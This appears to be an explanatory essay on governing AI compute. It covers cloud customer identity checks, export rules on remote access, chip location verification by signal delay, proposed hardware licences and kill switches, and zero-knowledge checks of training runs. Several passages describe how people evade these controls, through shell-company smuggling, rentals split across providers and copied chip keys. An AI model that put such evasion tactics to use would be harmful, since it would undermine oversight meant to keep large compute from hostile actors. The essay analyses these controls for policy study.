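A company in Shanghai that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can still rent them over the internet and train a model in a Malaysian data centre, with only data crossing the Chinese border. Controls on shipments miss this unless somebody finds out who is renting, so some AI safety researchers want cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The cypherpunks spent much of the 1990s on the opposite problem of how to pay for something without leaving a record of who bought it.

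### How a bank can sign a coin it never sees

The American cryptographer David Chaum published the basic method behind anonymous digital cash in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983). He worried that electronic payments would let a third party see whom a person paid, when and how much, and so learn a lot about where that person goes and whom they know. A digital coin is a number, so a bank has to sign it to show it is genuine. But a bank that sees the number while signing can recognise it when a shop pays it in. Chaum compared his solution to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The customer seals a slip inside, the bank signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip.

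The mathematical version uses RSA. Suppose the bank's public key is the pair (55, 3) and its private key is 27. At each step, everyone divides by 55 and keeps the remainder. Raising a number to the 27th power then undoes cubing it, because 55 is 5 × 11 and 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 × 10 = 40. The customer chooses 8 as the coin and 2 as a secret "blinding factor".

1. The customer cubes the blinding factor, which gives 8, and multiplies the coin by it. The product is 64, which leaves 9, and the customer sends 9 to the bank.
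2. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account, raises 9 to the 27th power and sends back the remainder, 4.
3. The customer divides 4 by the blinding factor and gets 2, which is the bank's signature on the coin.
4. A shop cubes 2, gets 8, and knows that the coin is valid.

The bank has seen only 9 and 4. When the shop deposits the coin 8 with its signature 2, the bank can confirm the signature but cannot tell which customer withdrew the coin. A customer with the coin 37 and the blinding factor 3 would also have sent 9, because 37 × 27 = 999, which leaves a remainder of 9. More computing power would not help the bank, since its records fit every possible coin equally well.

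With this scheme alone, anyone could pick a number, cube it and present the result as a signed coin, so a working system accepts only coins with a special form that a forger cannot produce this way. People can also copy a coin, so the bank keeps a list of spent coins and refuses any coin on it. In 1988 Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed coins that reveal the spender's identity only if the spender uses them twice.

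Chaum wanted digital cash to be less anonymous than paper cash, and he considered the ease of paying bribes and evading tax a fault of banknotes. His design hid only the link between the customer and the purchase, so the bank still knew who withdrew money and how much each shop received.

### Payment without identity

With Chaum's work in mind, Hal Finney told the Cypherpunks list in November 1992 that computers could liberate and protect people instead of controlling them. Encryption hides what a message contains, but a card payment to an anonymous email service would still show who used it. A bank that knows its customers can also refuse to serve them, so a government can shut down a publisher by pressuring its bank. Timothy May's plans went further than Chaum's, because his anonymous markets needed untraceable sellers as well as untraceable buyers.

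Chaum founded DigiCash to sell the idea. Mark Twain Bank in St. Louis began issuing its electronic cash in 1995, but few banks joined, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

That year Wei Dai described b-money, which needed no bank. Each participant would keep a record of how much money belonged to each pseudonym. To pay someone, a pseudonym's owner would broadcast a signed order to transfer the money. People would create new money by solving a computing problem and publishing the answer, in an amount that matched the cost of the work. Dai admitted that his first version was impractical because it relied on an anonymous broadcast channel that nobody could jam. His design left governments with no institution to license or to question about its customers. It also assumed that anyone could own computing power without explaining what it was for.

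In December 1998, by contrast, American banking regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule that would have required banks to identify their customers and watch for unusual transactions. One regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, received about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the agencies withdrew the plan in March 1999. But after the attacks of September 2001, Congress required banks to verify their customers' identities.

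### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks for cloud computing, modeled on those used by banks, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023. The US government would require cloud companies to keep records, report high-risk customers and identify customers who use enough compute to develop the most advanced models. Officials would adjust the compute threshold over time so that other developers would not face the checks.

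Egan and Heim thought cloud access would be easier to control than chip sales. A government cannot easily recall a chip it has allowed a company to export, but a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Their scheme would have done more than enforce export controls on China, because they also wanted early warning of sudden advances in AI, including those by American developers.

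President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, adopted part of the idea. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the department chose its own definition. Biden's order built on one that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names.

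In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined the two. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and record their addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses and payment details, including cryptocurrency wallet addresses. These records would have contained the link between a person and a purchase that Chaum had tried to hide. The large-model threshold applied only to reports on AI training, so a foreign student who rented one small server would still have had to prove their identity. A company also can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, including Americans.

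Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. Congress has since considered a much milder measure. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that in June Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce.

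Some identity checks took effect in January 2026 as conditions on licences to sell chips to China. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the licence applicant must give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

For years the government did not treat renting out a computer as an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed in 2014. A data centre could therefore legally rent computing power to a customer even if shipping the chips to that customer was prohibited.

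The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule depends on where the customer's company is based, so a data centre in France or Japan that serves a Chinese company can fall under it, although Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

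Compute is "significant" if the chips that provide the access have a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip like the H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 of them. According to Morrison Foerster, operators have to count linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. It isn't entirely clear whose use counts towards the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes compute supplied to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster describe compute supplied to "companies". If operators have to add up all their Chinese customers' use, a company that rents ten chips could face a licence requirement because of other customers' use. The law firm recommends that the industry comment on the threshold and on how to add up the chips during the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

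If a data centre operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will judge applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security.

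Exporters and data centres therefore have to find out where a customer has its headquarters, who ultimately owns it and whether anyone in an embargoed country controls it indirectly. They also need to know how much compute it uses and whether it passes any on to others. The rule still applies to a customer that registers a new company in Singapore if its parent is in Beijing.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if a data centre has no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including the arms-embargoed group, according to Morrison Foerster.

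This duty is much narrower than the one proposed in January 2024. A provider does not have to collect identity documents from every foreign customer, and small rentals need no licence. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because installing a chip there isn't an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Egan and Heim's scheme would have applied to American cloud companies, and so to much of the compute that the November rule leaves out.

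The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law so that the Commerce Department could regulate a foreign customer's use of a controlled chip over a network much as it regulates shipments. The department could then cover chips in American data centres too, but it would have to write rules saying which customers and uses needed a licence. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

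*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that bills like this one could do harm, because when Chinese developers rent chips outside China, the United States can monitor their work and cut off access almost at once, and American companies earn the profits. This is close to Egan and Heim's case for controlling access through the cloud. But cutting off a customer only helps if officials notice the danger before the customer downloads a finished model. Officials could still approve closely monitored rentals under the November rule, since they review each application individually.

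### Would ordinary users notice?

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer could do this with 29,000 chips in 100 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million.

Hardly any ordinary customer uses close to that much computing. A university group that rents 64 chips for a month uses 1,920 chip-days, about 1/1,500 of that amount. An identity check that started at 10²⁶ operations would affect only very large companies and governments.

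The November limit is lower. In 100 days, 750 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of 10²⁶. Renting them for that long would cost about $3.6 million at the same price, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Unlike a limit on training operations, the November limit also applies to chips that only run finished models. Even so, a hobbyist or a small laboratory would stay far below it, as long as officials count each customer separately.

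These margins will shrink. By the slowest estimate Peter Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that now needs 29,000 chips for 100 days would need about 1,070 of the same chips in three years. A government worried about that ability would then have to lower its threshold and check many more customers. Some proposals already set thresholds that low. MIRI's proposed treaty, for example, would register clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which many university departments could own.

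### The privacy objections

Identity checks create records that someone can steal. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on more than 21 million people. A foreign spy could learn from a cloud company's customer files which laboratory was about to train a large model and who ran it. Supporters can reply that cloud companies already hold names and payment details for billing, and that a stolen customer list, unlike a stolen store of Clipper keys, would not expose anyone's conversations.

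This reply is weaker if providers must also report what their customers are computing. Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could recognise large training runs from technical information, such as the number of chips and the traffic between them, without reading the customer's code or data. Cryptographic methods might reveal even less. With Chaum's coins, by contrast, the bank never had a record of purchases, so nobody had to promise to keep one safe.

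Critics also expect the checks to spread. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and inflation has since reduced the real value of that limit by more than four-fifths. A fixed limit on computing power similarly tightens as chips improve. When one chip can do the work of four H200s, fewer than 200 of them will reach the November threshold. Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold could prevent this, but officials could also lower it.

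Officials have another reason to widen the checks, because a customer could evade them by renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers, none of which would know about the other rentals. To catch this, the providers would have to share customer records or send them all to the government. Newer training methods that need less communication between sites make this tactic more useful, though splitting a large training run across many providers would still be awkward.

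Customers might worry less about scope creep if the public could comment before the rules changed. The November rule took effect three days after the government released its text, with public comments to come later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

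The last objection is that the checks exclude people because of where they come from. Formally, the November rule depends on where a company is headquartered and who owns it, not on its employees' citizenship. A Chinese engineer at a German firm can use the firm's rented chips, while a German engineer at a Chinese firm's Berlin office may lose access. The deemed-export rule is cruder because it depends on each person's nationality.

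A provider may find it safer to turn away any customer with a Chinese connection than to investigate who owns that customer. A week before the new rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that, after the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers that customers there had already ordered. Such a stoppage also affects local hospitals and universities with no links to China.

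Supporters can point to the exemptions and the individual review of applications, and argue that some unfairness is justified to keep large amounts of compute from a hostile military. Eric Hughes would probably have accepted a licence for a large machine more easily than a rule that its owner must investigate every tenant. The exemptions would not have mattered to Dai in 1995, because officials could revoke them.

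## Chip tracking and governance features built into hardware

Checking a cloud customer's identity doesn't help if someone has smuggled the chips out of the data centre. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explained that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor that legally imports the chips into a third country, such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Supporters of the chip controls therefore want to build part of the enforcement into the chips, using what they call hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are features of a chip or its firmware (the basic software that runs the device) that help to verify or enforce rules about where or how people use the chip.

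The mildest of these features shows roughly where a chip is, and Nvidia already supplies software for that. The strongest, which is still only a proposal, would stop a chip from working without official permission. Critics often attack both at once, and at least one politician who promotes location checks also wants compulsory licences.

### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

Satellite positioning doesn't work well for locating chips, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The usual proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted "landmark" server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, known as a challenge, which the chip signs with a private key stored inside it. The server then checks the signature with the matching public key. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the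 answer in advance or replay an old one. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

If the answer arrives 6 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the chip is at most 900 km away, because light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal had to travel there and back. That limit holds whatever the signal travelled through. If it went through optical fibre all the way, where light moves about two-thirds as fast, the limit drops to about 600 km.

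Network congestion, an indirect cable route, a slow response from the chip or a deliberate delay by its owner can make the chip look farther away than it is, so a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is distant. But no answer can arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so a quick one is strong evidence that the chip is close to the server.

How well response times can verify a chip's location depends on geography. A chip that answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 6 milliseconds must be within about 600 km of it, which rules out China. The same response to a server in Hanoi would not, because the Chinese city of Nanning is within that distance. Each millisecond of extra delay in fibre adds about 100 km to the possible distance, so the servers have to be near the data centres. IAPS estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or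 at most $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much in under half an hour in the quarter to April 2026. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the system might not need new ones.

Published estimates of accuracy differ. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected a country-level location, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to a secondhand report in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To get within 20 miles, a server could leave no more than about a third of a millisecond of the delay unexplained. Even then, it could not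 reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. It could easily tell either of them from Shenzhen, which matters much more for the export controls.

Location checks based on timing cannot show who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the tracking bill in Congress, points out that a server in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia would pass every location check, so governments would still need identity checks.

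Tampering is a bigger problem than timing. A valid signature proves only that the answer came from something holding the chip's private key. Anyone who copied the key or subverted the firmware could make a smuggled chip appear to be in a permitted place, and Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could do so. Smugglers also have unsupervised access to the chip for years. Designers therefore aim to make tampering too slow and expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, since one compromised chip is of little use for training a large model.

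A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The server would then get no response, which would be suspicious but would not prove smuggling, because chips also break and some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. Fist argued that the checks would still help the Bureau of Industry and Security, which he said had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. It could set aside the chips that had responded from the right place and use its few inspectors to check the rest.

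### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In May 2025 Nvidia still said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, though two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. That December Nvidia announced a location-tracking service for its customers' data-centre GPUs and stressed that it contained no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). The service, called Fleet Intelligence, is free and has an open-source version. It shows a company all its GPUs on one map, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It judges whether a chip is in an authorised place by combining data from the server with the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*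 (2026).

Fleet Intelligence was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security will use their records in its audits, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites to check that the chips are there. The announcement came just before Congress was due to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Chinese access to the company's chips. Bloomberg described it as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

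The requirement may prove narrow. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not said how many GPUs it has sold in total, when neoclouds must comply or what happens if they refuse. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, the signed self-reports the tool relies on work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the older H100 and H200, although the H100 demonstration shows that older chips can also sign a challenge.

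Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would certainly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if promising to use it helped get GPUs approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

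The new requirement also weakens the industry's claim that tracking may not be possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who sponsors the tracking bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Nvidia may not have kept this view private, since the CAIS Action Fund quotes it as having called location software "technically feasible to develop".

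Eighteen days after that interview, Nvidia announced that it would make its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers, so it presumably thinks the tool can work. But Fleet Intelligence helps a cooperative customer prove where its chips are. Nobody has publicly shown that such software can withstand a determined government that has the chips in its own laboratories.

### Stronger designs

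A location check does not show what a chip is computing, and it cannot stop a chip from working once it has reached the wrong country. Several proposals aim to add one or both of these abilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two reports from January 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The think tank's proposal includes usage reporting, in which chip owners would send the manufacturer data about their chips' processing. A government could then learn that thousands of chips were working together on one very large job, even in a country where it had no inspectors. The owner would keep full control of the chips but might have to reveal commercial secrets, such as when a new model is in training.

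RAND described a licence that would allow a chip to do a certain amount of processing before the owner had to renew it. A chip like the H200, working at the speed assumed earlier for a training run, would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about a month. The chip could count its own operations and check the manufacturer's signature on a new licence without a permanent internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down an honest owner's chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a scheme in which chips would need regular signatures to keep running.

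Another RAND idea, the "fixed set", would limit the number or kinds of other chips that a chip can communicate with. This would hinder large training runs while leaving most other uses unaffected. It needs no renewals, and nobody could use it to switch a chip off remotely. However, training methods that need less communication between chips would make it less effective.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious proposal. A separate security processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check the chip's work against a set of rules. These rules could cover location, licences or the size of a training run, and authorised parties could update them to meet unforeseen needs. The processor could enforce the rules locally without reporting the owner's data to anyone, so in principle it could protect privacy better than usage reporting. The design would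 also give great power to whoever writes the rules. In some versions, several governments would have to approve a change to the rules.

All four designs are still proposals, but some of the parts exist. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer, and cloud companies use this to assure customers that nobody has interfered with their work. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. A reliable operating licence would require much more, because a smuggler has far more to gain from defeating a feature that shuts the chip down than one that only reports its location.

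### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Three months later, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The act had not become law by early December, although the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed including such chip measures in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

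The June text would require companies to secure every exported AI data-centre chip with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it. It would not apply to consumer hardware or to chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
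- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The act would not necessarily require electronic chip tracking. A data centre with no internet connection could rely on inspectors, and the department could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

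The department would have 210 days from enactment to tell Congress which methods it had chosen, 270 days to propose rules and a year to bring them into force. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. Within two years it would have to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and it could require them up to two years after that.

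Laiba Rehman, a blogger who worries about extinction from AI and claims no legal expertise, thinks this is far too slow. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment of stronger ones. Under that bill, Commerce "shall" impose the stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, while the later versions use "may". Rehman also objects to "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Huizenga's June text is also weaker than the committee's version because it permits, but does not require, a rule that companies report chips whose location they could not confirm.

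Supporters and critics disagree about kill switches partly because they read different sentences. The CAIS Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" them. The June text says that nothing in it may be construed "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) The act therefore does not order the department to require a kill switch, but this wording does not ban one either. The same list of clauses preserves the department's other export enforcement powers, so if those already allow it to demand a kill switch as a condition of a licence, the act would not remove them.

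The Center for Cybersecurity Policy was more worried by the original Senate bill, which would have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips. The June text drops that phrase but still includes a study of methods to prevent "unauthorized use", and an expiring licence would be one such method.

### Is it another Clipper chip?

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its best-known attack on such features, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips. It describes Clipper as a centralised weakness that adversaries could exploit, and says Clipper's existence alone undermined users' confidence. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. But it accepts monitoring and diagnostic software if customers know about it and consent. This argument works well against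 a compulsory kill switch, but it doesn't rule out a location check that the owner installs, which Nvidia now requires from some customers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies the comparison to location checks too. It argues that any tracking feature gives attackers another way in, and cites the flaw that Blaze found in Clipper. The CAIS Action Fund counters with arguments about hardware, privacy and company control.

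The main difference between the two systems is that one exposes a conversation and the other a distance. But the CAIS Action Fund overstates the case when it says that companies keep the data unless there is a problem to report. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. The record would also be an attractive target for spies. The CAIS Action Fund also acknowledges that the power readings chip operators already collect could reveal when a company is training a model, so the privacy of a tool like Fleet Intelligence depends on how much of its data auditors can see.

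A location check needs no store of secret keys like the one Clipper's escrow agencies would have held. The private key never leaves the chip, and the server needs only the public key, which it could publish without harm. The manufacturer holds some powerful secrets, including the key it uses to sign firmware updates, but it already has those without location checks. An expiring licence would bring back the danger of a central key, because a thief who stole the licensing key could issue unlimited licences to smuggled chips, and a government that controlled it could refuse to renew anyone's licence.

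The harm from a failure also depends on the design. If a location check wrongly clears a smuggled chip, the government loses track of it. After a false alarm, an honest owner has to deal with investigators, though under the June text the rules must allow reasonable time to repair a fault. The chip keeps working in both cases, but a faulty licence system could stop thousands of chips at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that people could die if hospitals or other critical services depended on those chips. Even a simple location check adds code that attackers can study, and old chips may keep a flaw long after the manufacturer has fixed it in new ones. The export-grade ciphers of the 1990s caused harm in much the same way.

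The critics' best argument is that officials could extend the system later, as in May's story about home cameras. Updatable software makes this easier than Clipper's fixed hardware did. CSIS observed that an earlier draft of the act deferred telemetry and slowing chips down until after a feasibility study, rather than rejecting them. In 2025, Foster originally planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up as well as to track them. Newsroom America reports that he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect.

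Supporters can answer that Congress would have to pass Foster's bill separately, and that the June text requires officials to prioritize confidentiality and security when they consider stronger mechanisms. Any stronger requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not automatically cover chips already running abroad. But a later Congress could remove these legal limits, so a chip that cannot receive a shutdown order would offer firmer protection.

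Foreign buyers have the same worry but no say in what Congress requires. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but any government would be wary of hardware that a rival could learn to control. A customer in Malaysia or Brazil might prefer a Huawei chip to a tracked Nvidia one, much as some European banks preferred German encryption in the 1990s. Huawei's chips are slower and harder to get, however.

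The CAIS Action Fund expects tracking to help exports, because a government that cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers will restrict whole regions. The November 2026 licence requirement for five countries supports this argument. The June text would require the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for tracked chips, but not to adopt them.

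## Using cryptography to verify limits on compute

A location check can show that a chip is in Texas, but not what it is computing. This makes limits on training runs, such as those in MIRI's proposed treaty, hard to verify, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. An inspector could find out by reading the developer's code, data and weights, but few developers would agree to that, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The United States and China would be even less willing to show each other such secrets.

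In the 1980s cryptographers found ways to prove a statement about a secret without revealing the secret. Timothy May's 1988 manifesto named these "zero-knowledge" proofs among the tools that would let people trade out of the government's sight. Researchers now want to use them to let a company prove to a government that it has obeyed a limit on compute.

### The parts of a private check

A commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a record without revealing them. The developer runs the record through a one-way hash function, the kind Daniel Bernstein used to build Snuffle, and publishes the resulting fingerprint. If the developer later changes one character of the record, the record will no longer match the fingerprint. For a large record, such as a training dataset, the developer hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure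 is called a Merkle tree. If the record has about a million pieces, the developer can reveal one and prove that it belonged to the original record by supplying 20 other hashes.

The committed record may still have been false from the start, so the inspector also needs evidence from the hardware. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard proposed a signed log for this purpose in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). At random moments, each chip's firmware would hash the part of the model's weights in its memory and sign the hash with the chip's private key. The timing is random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

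A zero-knowledge proof shows that a secret record meets some condition. A small example of Claus Schnorr's method illustrates the idea. Everyone works with remainders after division by 23. The prover's secret is 7, and the prover has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

1. The prover picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The inspector replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover works out 3 × 7 + 4 = 25, divides by 11 (because the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps here) and sends the remainder, 3.
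4. The inspector checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8.

Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems use numbers so large that a lucky guess is practically impossible. The inspector learns nothing about the 7, because anyone can make up a matching set of messages without knowing it, by choosing the challenge and the reply first.

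A proof about AI has to cover billions of calculations. The developer turns them into equations, commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges about whether the equations hold. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this process is slow because AI chips are designed for quick, approximate arithmetic on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits. Checking the finished proof usually takes seconds or less.

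A trusted execution environment is a faster substitute for a zero-knowledge proof. It is a sealed section of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The developer loads the secret record, and the processor runs an agreed program on it and signs the result together with a hash of the program. The inspector has to trust the company that made the processor, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptographic assumptions that anyone can study.

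### One check, from training run to verdict

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a design for checking a whole training run. The design relies on hashes from the developer's machines and from a device on the cables between them, rather than on a log kept by each chip. Under a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, for example, a developer might declare a maximum of 4 × 10²⁵, roughly what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

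1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights, a description of a single training step and the declared maximum. Only the maximum is public.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains for one step on them and proves that the step followed the description, which ties the commitment to real machines.
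3. As training continues, the developer's GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step. The auditor's device on the cables hashes the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor signs the end of the log, so that the developer can no longer alter it, and only then reveals which steps to check.
5. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights, runs the step again and proves that the results match the earlier hashes. The auditor picks 4,605 entries at random. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.
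6. The proofs carry a running total of operations. The auditor accepts the run if the proofs are valid and the total is no higher than the declared maximum.

The auditor sees neither the data nor the weights, but can work out how many layers the model has and roughly how big it is.

The check depends on step 4, because a developer who knew which training steps the auditor would pick could do only those honestly. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific training runs, makes the choices unpredictable by deriving them from a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

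Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who have not built the whole system, estimate that it would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network), and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. Most of the extra cost comes from making the GPUs' calculations exactly repeatable. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, so a rerun normally gives a slightly different answer, and that difference could hide cheating. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Repeating the work of a finished model is easier. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced language-model outputs bit for bit across several types of Nvidia GPU.

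### Shavit's monitoring scheme and the sampling calculation

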